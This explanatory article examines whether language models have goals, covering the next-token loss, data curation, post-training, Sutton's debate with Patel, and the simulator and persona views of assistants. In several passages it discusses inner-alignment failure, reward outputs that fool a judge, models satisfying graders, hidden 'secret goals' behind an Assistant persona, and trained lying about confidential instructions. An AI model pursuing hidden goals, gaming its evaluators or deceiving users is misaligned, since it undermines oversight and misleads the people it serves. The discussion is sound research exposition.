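# Goal specification in the self-supervised training objectives of language models

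## Who chooses a language model's training objective, and what it specifies

A large language model is a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every word or word-piece that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. Developers choose a training objective, a quantity that measures how well the model is doing, and a training program changes the weights a little at a time to improve it. When lower values are better, researchers call this quantity the loss.

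Goal specification is how people determine what a system will steer towards. This is harder with a language model than with a thermostat, where someone just turns a dial, because the objective in the longest stage of the model's training measures only how well it predicts text. People then use the model to answer medical questions, write software and carry out tasks on the web. Researchers disagree about whether such a system has goals, and about whether it picks up the goals of the people whose writing it learned from. Some want to bring purposes into training in another way. These disputes all depend on what the objective is and who set it.

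### Learning from text without labels

Much of machine learning used to rely on data labelled by people. They labelled thousands of photographs "cat" or "dog", and a model learned to reproduce the labels. In self-supervised learning, the training program instead holds back part of the data and uses that part as the answer. For a language model, the missing part is the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Given "The cheque is in the", the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The training program scores the model on the probability it gave to the token that comes next in the original text, perhaps "post", then repeats the process for the following token.

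The score at each place is −log p(token | preceding text), where the upright bar reads "given". Over a text of T tokens, the next-token loss is the average:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(token t | tokens 1 to t−1)

In *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians*, Ji, Yuan and colleagues (2025) write the loss as a sum rather than an average, which doesn't change which model does best on a text of fixed length. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it probability 1, one bit if 1/2, two bits if 1/4, and about 6.6 bits if 1/100. For each weight, the training program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

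The loss measures only how predictable a text is to the model, so an honest letter and a fraudulent one can score the same. Suppose a bank truthfully tells a customer in a letter that her account is overdrawn, while a fraudster writes to her that the account is frozen and asks for her password. If the model gives every token of both letters a probability of 0.25, each token has a loss of −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits, and both letters average 2 bits per token, whatever their length. If the fraudster relies on stock phrases and the model gives each of his tokens a probability of 0.5 instead, his letter averages 1 bit per token, which is a better score than the bank's.

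The training objective still specifies a definite target, which is to match the frequencies in the training text. Suppose that a certain opening line in that text leads to an honest letter nine times in ten and a fraudulent one the tenth time, and that a single token settles which. The average loss on that token is lowest, at 0.47 bits, when the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the honest continuation and 0.1 to the other. A model that gave 0.99 to the honest continuation would average 0.68 bits, and training would push it back towards 0.9. Whoever decides which letters go into the text, and how often, therefore also decides which predictions the objective favours. If the fraudulent letters were removed, giving 0.99 to the honest continuation would produce a lower loss than giving it 0.9.

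### What people choose and what the data supply

People choose the loss, the text, the weighting of the text and the point at which training stops. Only the individual targets, the particular next tokens, come from the data. (Even those had a writer: usually a person, and increasingly another model that developers ran to produce or rewrite training text.)

These choices are easiest to see in Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models. The models are modest in size, at 7 and 32 billion weights, and the companies with the largest models disclose far less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists this lack of public information among the main gaps in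 the evidence.

Next-token prediction is one of several training objectives that developers have used. Ji and colleagues also list restoring deliberately corrupted text and judging whether one sentence follows another. Developers came to prefer next-token prediction because it is simple and efficient, works at very large scale and gives good results on a wide range of tasks. Some researchers now want to alter it.

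Developers also choose the training text. The Olmo team started from 252.6 billion web documents. They dropped pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and everything that their language detector did not class as English. These filters removed 84.6% of the collection, leaving 38.8 billion documents, and deleting duplicates reduced those to 9.7 billion. The team also trained a small classifier to score each page for quality. They used collections of instructions, plain-language explanations and conversations with chatbots as good examples, and a sample of web text as bad ones. Pages therefore scored higher the more they resembled the kind of writing people want from an assistant, which introduced a purpose into pretraining without changing the loss formula.

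After adding scientific papers, code and other sources, Ettinger and colleagues had a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens, from which they drew a training mix of 5.93 trillion. To choose the proportions, they trained many small models, with 30 million weights each, on different mixtures. They scored these models on a set of tests, fitted equations that predict the scores from the mixture, and solved for the mixture with the best predicted average. It had much larger shares of science, mathematics and software than the raw web text. When they switched to tests that emphasised question answering, mathematics or coding, the same procedure produced mixtures that favoured that ability. Within each topic, they then repeated the pages that scored best for quality. One example schedule drops the bottom 40% of pages and includes the top 5% seven times, which is much like counting the loss on those pages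 seven times.

*Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats data selection, reweighting and mixing as versions of one problem: choosing data for their usefulness, which depends partly on the capability developers want.

Developers also decide when to stop training. Ji and colleagues describe a well-known rule of thumb, the Chinchilla scaling law, under which the most efficient use of a training budget is roughly 20 tokens of text for each weight. They put the recommended amount for a model with 8 billion weights at about 200 billion tokens. The makers of Llama 3 trained a model of that size on 15 trillion, some 75 times as many, and it was still improving. Training a small model beyond the recommended amount can be worth the expense because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. The Olmo team planned to train their 32-billion-weight model on a single pass through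 their data mix, but stopped early, at 5.5 trillion tokens.

Developers can choose an objective without foreseeing what it will produce. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that 97.5% of the computing time the Olmo developers used for data mixing and midtraining (a stage that follows the main run) went to development, such as trial runs, rather than to the final runs. They had to find out by experiment what each mixture did. Some effects can be unexpected. Ji and colleagues cite a finding that starting from a model pretrained on computer code raised scores on reasoning in ordinary language by a relative 8.2%. The developers of such a model chose the code, but they did not specify the gain in reasoning in any formula.

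### Four things that go by the name of "the goal"

Suppose an energy company wants an assistant that sorts out customers' bills. People might call any of four different things the assistant's goal.

The designers' purpose is what the company wants, which is correct bills and fewer complaints. The training objective is the quantity that training improves, which in pretraining is the next-token loss. The trained model may also steer towards an outcome, meaning that it keeps bringing that outcome about when circumstances vary. The outcome might be a correct bill, but it might equally be a customer who sounds satisfied. The task in the prompt is what a particular customer types, such as "Work out why my March bill doubled."

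Most users encounter a model's "goal" as the prompt they type, which does not change the model's weights. In Ji and colleagues' notation, the parameters stay fixed and the input changes, so a request alters only the preceding text in p(token | preceding text). A few worked examples in the prompt can be enough to get a model to perform a new task without further training. AI agents, which are models with access to tools such as a web browser, rely heavily on prompts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users often state an agent's goals in ordinary language. A user can therefore give a model a task without resolving whether the model has any lasting goal of its own.

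*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is a standard treatment of the difference between what training selects for and what a system pursues. It gives the example of a bottle cap, which someone designed to hold water in. The designer searched for a way to do this, but the cap itself does no searching. The paper uses "purpose" for what something else optimised a system to do, and "goal" for what the system itself optimises for. "Purpose" in this sense is therefore close to the training objective, and not to the wishes of designers or users. Every machine-learning system has been through some optimisation, but on the paper's account, whether a given system itself optimises for something depends on how it works inside and cannot be determined from behaviour alone.

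Researchers throughout the field now use two terms from the same work. Outer alignment is a match between the training objective and the designers' purpose. Inner alignment is a match between the trained model's own goal and the training objective, and a system can have either kind of alignment without the other.

Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example in which an agent learns to find its way through mazes where every door happens to be red. The training program gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. During training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score in every maze, so the designers can't tell from the score which goal the agent has. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the doors, or it may skillfully find its way to the red objects. The second outcome is a failure of inner alignment alone, because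 the designers specified exactly what they wanted and still got an agent with a different goal.

Their strict definition covers only models that search through possible outputs or plans and rank them by an objective that the model explicitly represents. They call such a model a mesa-optimiser, and they allow that a trained network may not be one, in which case it has no inner objective to align. They add in a footnote that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent goals that worry them. Later writers often use the term more loosely. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, first describes inner alignment as the question of whether a system robustly fulfils the objective it was given, then gives the strict version. The looser reading suits language models better, since few people can say with confidence what kind of search, if any, these models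 perform internally.

In pretraining, there is a wide gap between what developers want and what the objective specifies, and hardly anyone disputes this. Developers value next-token prediction for what it produces rather than for its own sake. They use it because text is plentiful and because a model that learns to predict text acquires a broad command of language, which they can then adapt. It is harder to tell what goal, if any, the trained model has. A low loss shows that the model predicts well, but a model could predict well with the goal of doing so, with some other goal, or with no goal at all.

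In psychology, extrinsic motivation comes from a result outside the activity, such as wages or an exam mark. Intrinsic motivation comes from the activity itself, as when a child takes a clock apart to see how it works. Machine-learning researchers use the same words for the source of a reward, the number an agent is trained to increase. An extrinsic reward depends on success at a task that somebody set, while an intrinsic reward is computed from the agent's own experience. For example, a common way to produce curiosity is to give the agent a larger reward the worse it predicted what it just saw.

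Next-token pretraining fits neither description well. No one grades the model on a finished task, but pretraining involves nothing like curiosity either. A curious agent gets more reward by going where its predictions fail, whereas pretraining only reduces prediction error, on text that the developers, not the model, chose.

### What happens after pretraining

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If it receives a question, it may answer, or it may add three more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers then train it in further stages.

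Midtraining comes first, and usually keeps the next-token loss but changes the text. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) write in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that frontier models now include this stage, though developers have published little about how they build it. Their recipe uses hundreds of billions of tokens, mostly records of real software projects, with a small share of transcripts of agents at work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives target proportions of 45% coding, 30% science and mathematics, 15% general knowledge, and 10% data retained from pretraining so that the model would not lose what it had learned.

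Post-training begins after pretraining, often with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example answers that show the behaviour developers want. The loss is still next-token prediction. Preference tuning trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. The reward may come from human judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct.

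This last step changes what the objective specifies. Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 for the honest letter and 0 for the fraudulent one. If the model writes the honest letter with probability p, its expected reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The best value of p is therefore 1, however common fraud was in the training text, whereas under the next-token loss it was 0.9, the honest letter's frequency in that text. Developers often add a penalty for straying too far from the earlier model, which pulls the optimum back somewhat. The reward still depends only on the judge's verdict, so a dishonest letter that fools the judge also earns 1, and outer alignment now depends on the judge rather than the text.

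The share of training that is of this kind varies between models, and for most commercial models only the company knows it. For the reasoning version of the larger Olmo 3 model, Morrison and colleagues count about 97,000 hours of processor time for preference tuning and reinforcement learning in the final runs, against roughly 1.05 million for pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the ideal share of computation for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for models with 50 million weights to 28% at 680 million, though these are tiny models and the trend may not continue. Computing time is also a poor measure of how much each stage of training influences the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.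 Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning as part of a training corpus of more than 10 trillion text tokens.

An argument that assumes a language model only predicts text is therefore about base models. The assistants people used in 2026 had also been through a good deal of reinforcement learning, so conclusions about pure predictors don't apply to them without further evidence. The assumption needs some care even for base models. The Olmo developers included instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for later stages, so by then it has already learned to predict text that its developers selected, and partly generated, to make it a better assistant.

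## The view that prediction gives a system no goal

Richard Sutton thinks next-token prediction gives a system no goal. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, developed much of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award. He gave his reasons in a September 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. His argument is about prediction, but he applied it to large language models in general, including those that developers had already trained with rewards.

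### Sutton's argument

Sutton starts from the definition of intelligence given by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. On this view, something without goals merely behaves, as a river does. When Sutton asked Patel to agree that language models have no goals, Patel answered that their goal is to predict the next token. "That's not a goal," Sutton replied. "It doesn't change the world." He argued that the tokens arrive whether or not the system predicts them, and that a system that only predicts, however accurately, has no "substantive goal".

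The argument that a predictor lacks a goal depends on the claims that a goal concerns changing the world and that a predictor has no influence on what it predicts. It doesn't need McCarthy's definition, which adds only that a system without a goal isn't intelligent.

In pretraining, a predictor does lack influence over the text it receives next. Suppose the text reads "The cheque is in the post" and the model puts most of its probability for the last word on "drawer". The text still continues from "post".

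Unlike in pretraining, a base model influences its own input when it generates text, although pretraining gave it no reward for using that influence well. Each token it produces joins the text it reads before producing the next. If it writes in a letter that a cheque is in a drawer, for example, the rest of the letter has to account for that.

Sutton also argues that without a goal there is no right thing to say. An agent that learns while it acts needs some way to tell whether an action was good, and in reinforcement learning the right action is the one that brings reward. He uses chess to explain how this works when the reward comes much later. The player learns a value function, which estimates from each position how the game will turn out. Capturing a piece raises the estimate, and the rise reinforces the move that led to the capture. Every move can therefore be scored against the goal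 of winning, and Sutton sees nothing comparable for a remark in a conversation.

Sutton disputes the idea that the next token in the text gives pretraining a right answer. He responds that this token records what a person did in that situation, and that a system in normal use is never given such an answer to check against. The earlier example, in which nine in ten letters are honest and the rest are fraudulent, supports him. The best forecast matches those frequencies but gives no reason to write one kind of letter rather than the other, and a base model that samples from this forecast will write a fraudulent letter one time in ten.

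Sutton is less convincing on prior knowledge. Patel suggested that imitation gives a model a prior, a reasonable starting point for later learning from experience. Sutton objected that a prior is an initial belief about the truth, and that if no utterance is right, there is no truth to have beliefs about. But knowledge gathered without a goal can serve a goal that someone adds later. A person who has read through a thousand chess games with no interest in winning will still play better than a beginner when she later tries to win.

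Sutton also denies that language models predict what will happen. Patel pointed out that anyone can ask a model how a user is likely to reply. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but said a different reply would not surprise it, meaning that it would not change as a result. This is wrong about pretraining, in which a model predicts both sides of a conversation and its weights are adjusted after every error. It is closer to correct for an assistant in use, whose weights stay the same after an unexpected reply, although the reply can alter what the assistant writes next because it is now part of the input.

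### Patel's replies

In a follow-up essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argues that imitation and reinforcement learning are not different in kind. He describes imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. The model guesses the next token and receives a reward in proportion to how well it predicted the true one.

Whether this works depends on what counts as the model's action. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the honest letter. If the action is the forecast itself, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to whichever letter turns up, the expected reward is

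0.9 × log₂ p + 0.1 × log₂(1 − p)

This is the next-token loss with its sign reversed, so the best value of p is again 0.9. So far Patel is right. But reinforcement learning on language models normally scores the text that a model writes, rather than its forecast. If the model picks a letter and earns 1 for matching the text and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is

0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

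which is highest at p = 1. The model would do best by always writing the honest letter, because that is the likelier match. The two schemes train different behaviour, and pretraining is the first.

The guess does not affect what comes next in either scheme. When an episode ends after one token, the action has nothing later to influence, and Sutton said this influence was missing. Patel has shown that pretraining contains something like a reward, but this does not answer Sutton's main objection.

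Patel concedes another objection, that the true token is only what a human was likely to say, not "ground truth". He thinks it matters more whether imitation helps a model learn from ground truth later, and says it already has. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and that write entire working applications. They could not have started with an untrained model, because a model that picked tokens at random would never produce a proof. Every attempt would earn 0, and training would have nothing to reinforce.

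Sutton had said in the interview that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle but has always turned out badly in practice, because researchers get locked into it. He also denied that imitation is basic to how animals learn, arguing that nobody shows an infant how to move its eyes and that squirrels don't go to school. Patel countered that seal hunting in the Arctic has too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so each generation has to learn it by copying its elders. Sutton accepted the example but called such learning a small addition to trial and error. In his essay, Patel adds that the Go program AlphaGo, which learned from human games, was already superhuman, although AlphaZero played better without them.

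Whether prediction is a good place to start is a separate question from whether it supplies a goal. Sutton and Patel disagree less about goals than they appear to in the interview. Patel writes that developers first make a base model by pure imitation and then apply reinforcement learning "to make it a coherent agent with goals and self-awareness". If the goals come from reinforcement learning, Sutton could be right that base models lack them but wrong about most of the models people use.

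### Proofs, and what Sutton said in 2026

Patel's strongest example in the interview was the Olympiad model, which seems to have the goal of getting mathematics problems right. Sutton answered that mathematics differs from the physical world, where a system has to learn the consequences of actions. He said that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is computation, much like standard planning. He allowed that models doing mathematics "can have a goal to find the proof", and that people in some way give them that goal.

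Conceding that finding a proof can be a goal means conceding that a goal need not concern the outside world, since finding a proof changes nothing there except what someone has written down. Searching for a proof does have two features that pretraining lacks: a result that the system's own outputs can achieve or fail to achieve, and a check on whether they have achieved it. Having both is a better test for a goal than changing the outside world. Writing a program that has to pass tests also meets this test.

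Sutton's statements in 2026 partly adopt this test. In May he told an audience at MIT that an intelligent agent "has to be able to tell herself that it's doing well", according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). In June he argued that discovery takes three steps: producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he was criticising "ordinary" generative AI, meaning models that do not evaluate their own output as they run. He described several systems that do evaluate their output in this way as "capable of true creativity and true discovery", including AlphaProof, which works on mathematical proofs, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

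In September 2025 Sutton said that language models were an attempt to do without a goal or a sense of better or worse. By June 2026 he was crediting Claude Code, which runs on a large language model, with discovery, because tests can show whether the code it writes works. The Decoder does not quote him as saying that Claude Code has a goal, but he had said that the purpose of a goal is to tell better from worse.

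In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton again calls having a goal a "central part of intelligence". Javed is his former student, and the two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually. Sutton also estimates that the capable use of language makes up 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with his 2025 statement that a system without goals is not intelligent, unless he means that language is one component of intelligence and does not make a system intelligent by itself.

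In this conversation, though, Javed's main complaint is that a language model's weights never change once people start using it. He doesn't object to pretraining or post-training themselves, only to stopping there. He allows some exceptions. As he understands it, the company behind Cursor, a code editor, collects data from many users of its autocomplete model and updates the weights in one batch. He counts this as continual learning, but an inefficient kind, because a single user can't teach the model anything specific.

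Freezing a system's weights limits what it can learn but does not remove its goal. AlphaZero, for example, still plays to win after its training ends.

Sutton and Javed's conversation also gives more of Sutton's reasons for setting mathematics apart. In mathematics and board games, people already know what each step does. Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs, determines exactly how a step changes the state of a proof. Sutton thinks the field lacks a system that learns for itself how the world responds to its actions and then plans with what it has learned. This objection concerns competence in the open world. A system that predicts the effects of its actions badly could still be trying to achieve something.

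### Organisms and passive models

Some neuroscientists and philosophers make a similar distinction between language models and living things. They describe the brain as a generative model that predicts sensory input, and they liken this to a language model's prediction of text. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) argue that the likeness is limited because an organism uses its model to stay alive. The model has to "capture and control the sensory consequences of action". The organism continually tests its model by acting, which they consider essential to genuine understanding. They call the models that generative AI systems learn "passive".

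The theory behind this is active inference, which holds that perception and action both reduce the mismatch between what an organism predicts and what it senses. Suppose a body predicts a temperature of 37°C and senses 36°C. If it revised its prediction to 36°C, and then to 35°C as it cooled further, its predictions would stay accurate but it would eventually die. Instead it shivers, which brings its temperature back to 37°C. *A tale of two densities*, a paper on active inference, accordingly treats an organism's generative model as a control system that selects actions to keep the organism within survivable limits.

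According to the theory of active inference, a prediction can itself be a goal if the system holds on to it and changes the world to fit, as a body does when it shivers to keep its expected temperature. A language model in pretraining can only revise its predictions. Sutton treats predicting and having a goal as different kinds of activity, but proponents of active inference would say that pretraining lacks only the action needed to turn predictions into goals.

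In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) define "passive" more exactly, to mean that someone other than the learner selects and curates the training data. They accept that an interactive stage can follow pretraining, but note that it is typically much shorter. They also think AI developers build things in the wrong order. People first build a model of the world by acting in it and then learn language on top of that model, whereas robot developers often start with a language model and attach everything else to it.

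Their simplest example is the worm *C. elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons. In recordings of 109 neurons from an immobilized worm, the activity still ran through patterns that correspond to crawling forward, reversing and turning. Pezzulo and colleagues interpret this as a minimal model of what the worm can do, containing very little about its surroundings. A base model is nearly the opposite, since it has learned a great deal about the world from what people have written but has had no actions of its own to learn about.

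In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) replied to the 2024 paper before it came out in print. They think the passivity of language models is "mostly a matter of degree". Every token a model writes to a user is a small action. People carry out plans a model wrote, other software takes its output as input, and its text ends up on web pages that later models learn from. Models lack fast feedback on these effects. An organism constantly senses the results of its actions, while developers trained a new generation of language models only about once a year, and that training mostly did not draw on what the previous generation had done.

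They list three ways developers might close the gap. A model's output could enter the training text of its successor, developers could fine-tune on conversations with users, or the weights could change continuously as people use the model. Developers now do the first deliberately when they train on text that other models wrote. Cursor, as Javed describes it, does something close to the second, and he and Sutton want to build the third.

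Kulveit and colleagues predict that, as the feedback loop tightens, models will learn to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody is trying to make them more like agents. They derive this from the theory and report no experiment. The prediction may not hold for ordinary next-token training, which treats the text as fixed when computing each weight update. If a model's outputs happened to make the web more predictable, the update would not reinforce them for that effect. Reinforcement learning does reinforce outputs for their effects when those effects enter the reward.

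### After reinforcement learning and tool use

Sutton's description fits the energy company's billing assistant when it is a base model continuing a transcript of a customer complaint. In training, the model could not affect the text it read, and the loss did not rank a correct bill above a plausible wrong one.

Suppose the company then trains the assistant with rewards, using a checking program that gives 1 for a bill that agrees with the meter readings and 0 for one that doesn't. The assistant's output now determines the reward, and some answers are better than others, so the claims that a predictor has no influence and that there is no right thing to say don't apply to this stage. If the company also gives the assistant access to customer accounts, it can look up the March bill, find that the reading was an estimate, request a real one and correct the charge. Each query affects what the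 assistant reads next, so it meets the consequences of its actions, which is much of what Pezzulo and colleagues found missing in passive models. If the rewarded training includes the tools, those consequences also shape the weights.

Other parts of the two arguments still hold. The weights still stop changing when training ends. People still choose the tasks and write the checks for them, and Patel, setting out the best case for Sutton's view, calls these training environments "human furnished playgrounds". Such a model therefore remains partly passive by the 2026 definition, because it produces its own attempts but does not choose what to attempt. The assistant also has nothing at stake itself, since it will not die if the bill is wrong.

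How much that last point matters depends on how one defines a goal. If a goal must help its holder survive, the billing assistant has none, but neither does a chess program. Sutton could not accept that definition, since he regards reward as arbitrary and gives winning at chess as an example. If a goal is an outcome that a system steers towards across varied circumstances, the assistant may well have one. A researcher could test this by changing the tariffs, feeding the assistant misleading complaints and breaking the database, then checking whether it still arrives at a correct bill. Sutton and Patel argue from general principles and famous results, and neither describes such a test. The Olympiad gold medal shows that a model can reach correct proofs on unfamiliar problems, but a model that aimed only to satisfy the graders could also have won it.

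The same definition leaves room for doubt about base models. Sutton infers what the trained system lacks from what its training objective lacks. Kulveit and colleagues note that some researchers reject this inference because a trained model differs from the process that trained it. A base model that has learned to continue a fraudster's letter may write sentence after sentence that brings the reader closer to giving up her password. Sutton has good grounds for saying that the next-token loss never rewarded getting the password, but this doesn't show that the model can't steer towards getting it.

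## The view that models acquire goals from the people they predict

People usually write because they want something, such as a job or an apology. To predict their text well, a model has to account for what they want, and several writers conclude that models acquire goals, or something like goals, in this way. Most of them would agree with Sutton that the next-token loss gives the network no goal of its own, but they think he overlooks the goals it has to model to predict well.

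### Why prediction rewards guessing what a writer wants

Suppose a model is partway through a letter to a shop: "The kettle I bought from you on 3 March stopped working after two days." Say that 60% of the letters that begin like this come from customers who want their money back, and 40% from customers who want a new kettle. The next sentence reads, "I have since bought another one elsewhere." If 30% of the refund seekers write something like that, but only 2% of the others do, then the probability that this writer wants a refund is

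0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.02) = 0.18 / 0.188 ≈ 0.96

The letter goes on, "I would therefore like a", and the next token is "refund" or "replacement", depending on what the writer wants. A model that does not use the clue and gives "refund" a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.76 bits on that token. A model that uses the clue and gives "refund" a probability of 0.96 has an average loss of 0.25 bits, so training favours weights that use the clue.

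A model could do this by linking "bought another one" to "refund", without representing the writer's aim. But the aim affects many parts of the letter. A customer who wants her money back is more likely to give her bank details and turn down a voucher, while one who wants a kettle gives a delivery address. With ten clues and ten consequences, a model that learned every pairing separately would need 100 links, while a model with one internal variable for the writer's aim would need 20. The loss doesn't require such a variable, but having one lets a model predict well with fewer links.

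Pretraining on a customer's letter to a shop rewards a model for working out that the customer wants a refund, but not for getting her one. The target is the letter she wrote, which may not be the one most likely to succeed. If customers tend to lose their temper in the third paragraph, a model that predicts the outburst gets a lower loss, even though the outburst hurts the customer's chances. If the text continues with the shop's reply, the model has to predict refusals as well as payments.

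### Inferring an author's beliefs and aims

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) claims that models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text, and that these representations affect what the model writes, much as a person's intentions affect what she writes.

He breaks writing down into steps. A person with beliefs B and desires D forms an intention I to communicate something, then puts it into words as an utterance U. The probability of an utterance is therefore

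p(U) = Σ p(B, D) × p(I | B, D) × p(U | I)

where the sum runs over all the possible beliefs, desires and intentions. The training text contains only the utterances, so the model learns an approximation of p(U). Estimating the hidden quantities on the right helps it do so. The kettle calculation is a small case of this, with two possible desires.

To test whether a network would learn to model authors, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without telling it who wrote which. When the network wrote its own articles, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author and the rest only an O-type author. A simple classifier reading the network's internal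 activity at the fifth token could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for A-type articles, it wrote A-type statements 89% of the time.

These invented authors differ only in what they believe, and none of them wants anything. Andreas draws his evidence about real language from other researchers' experiments. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit learned to track whether a reviewer was praising or complaining, with 92% accuracy, and raising or lowering its value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Li and colleagues (2021) studied models reading laboratory instructions. When they edited a model's representation of a beaker to indicate that the beaker was empty, the model never wrote an instruction to pour it out.

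The evidence about desires is weaker. Lin and colleagues (2022) asked models questions whose most common answer online is wrong. About 38% of the answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" who wanted to inform, and fewer than 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. Andreas takes this to mean that the model can represent an author's desire to tell the truth. It may, but the experiment measured only answers, and nobody located the desire inside the model as Radford's group located the tone of a review. Andreas himself calls the results "narrow slices useful for specific tasks".

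He does not think the model as a whole believes or wants anything. Its training text comes from people who disagree with one another, so a belief belongs only to the author the model is representing at the time. When the model writes from scratch, it doesn't start from a chosen author. If it produces "I have since bought another one elsewhere" in a letter, the rest of the letter has to suit an imaginary customer who wants a refund.

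### Characters and the network that produces them

The pseudonymous writer janus made a more sweeping claim in the September 2022 essay "Simulators". Scott Alexander explains on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that earlier writers on AI safety had argued over three designs: agents that pursue a goal without further instruction, genies that carry out orders, and oracles that answer questions. Janus argued that language models are simulators rather than any of these, and that the people and things that appear in their text are "simulacra".

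Janus compares the network to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a student does in an exam, but a wrong answer shows a gap in her knowledge, not a flaw in the laws. Similarly, the network determines how a text unfolds, and the customer demanding a refund is a character in that text. The network could just as easily write a shop manager who is determined not to pay, or both sides of the correspondence. If it shared the customer's goal, it would tend to make the manager give in, and nothing in pretraining favours that.

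The customer, though, may well have a goal. Suppose a person plays the shop and asks for a receipt. The customer says she has lost it and offers a bank statement, then refuses the voucher the shop offers her. If the text keeps moving toward a refund whatever the shop does, something is steering it toward that outcome.

Janus attributes that steering to the character. This helps predict the model's behavior, because changing the prompt can change both the character and its goal. It also explains why a wrong answer may show only that the model was simulating someone who didn't know the answer. But the physics comparison makes the character look more separate from the network than it is. A student has her own brain, while the network computes everything the customer does, so a researcher looking for the customer's goal would have to examine that computation too.

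### The assistant as a character

ChatGPT and Claude each seem to stay the same character across conversations, while a base model does not. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain this difference by extending the idea of characters to post-training. The three work at Anthropic and credit their ideas to Andreas, janus and others who wrote between 2022 and 2025. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to produce many personas, and post-training selects and refines one, which they call the Assistant. In a short public statement, Anthropic tells users that they are "talking not to the AI itself but to a character".

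Marks and colleagues suggest that post-training does this because each example is evidence about the character. Suppose the base model behind the energy company's assistant considers two clerks equally likely, one careful and one glib. A customer asks why her bill has doubled, and the answer in the training example is "I don't know yet, so I'll check the meter reading." If the careful clerk would say this half the time and the glib one a tenth of the time, the odds on the careful clerk rise to 5 to 1 after this example and 25 to 1 after a second like it. Marks and colleagues think it goes too far to treat post-training as nothing but this kind of updating, but they still use the idea to make predictions. For example, they predict that training an assistant to deny knowing its confidential instructions will make it more willing to lie in general, so developers would do better to train it to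 say that it can't reveal them.

Some of the support comes from 2025 research on models' internal activity. Lu and colleagues found a direction in this activity that tracks how much a model behaves like an AI assistant. The same direction exists in the base model, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Pushing the activity the other way makes models respond as if they were not assistants. Wang and colleagues found that a feature that activates on quotations from morally questionable characters also drives bad behaviour that fine-tuning had brought out in GPT-4o. Marks and colleagues caution that representations left over from pretraining may be easier to find than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

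They also give an example of a goal that probably came from people's writing. When they started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". The paperclip-making AI is a common example in discussions of AI risk, and they find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged that goal. The answer that followed was harmless, and although the model had described a character with a secret goal, nothing in the exchange shows the model pursuing one.

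It is less clear whether the Assistant accounts for everything the model steers towards. On one view, called the "shoggoth" view after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, the network has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system, and only the characters it runs have goals.

Marks and colleagues also describe a possibility in between, in which a simple mechanism determines which character the model plays. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a dishonest Alice or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob tells the truth as he knows it, but the system still misleads the user, and someone who looked only for a dishonest character would miss this.

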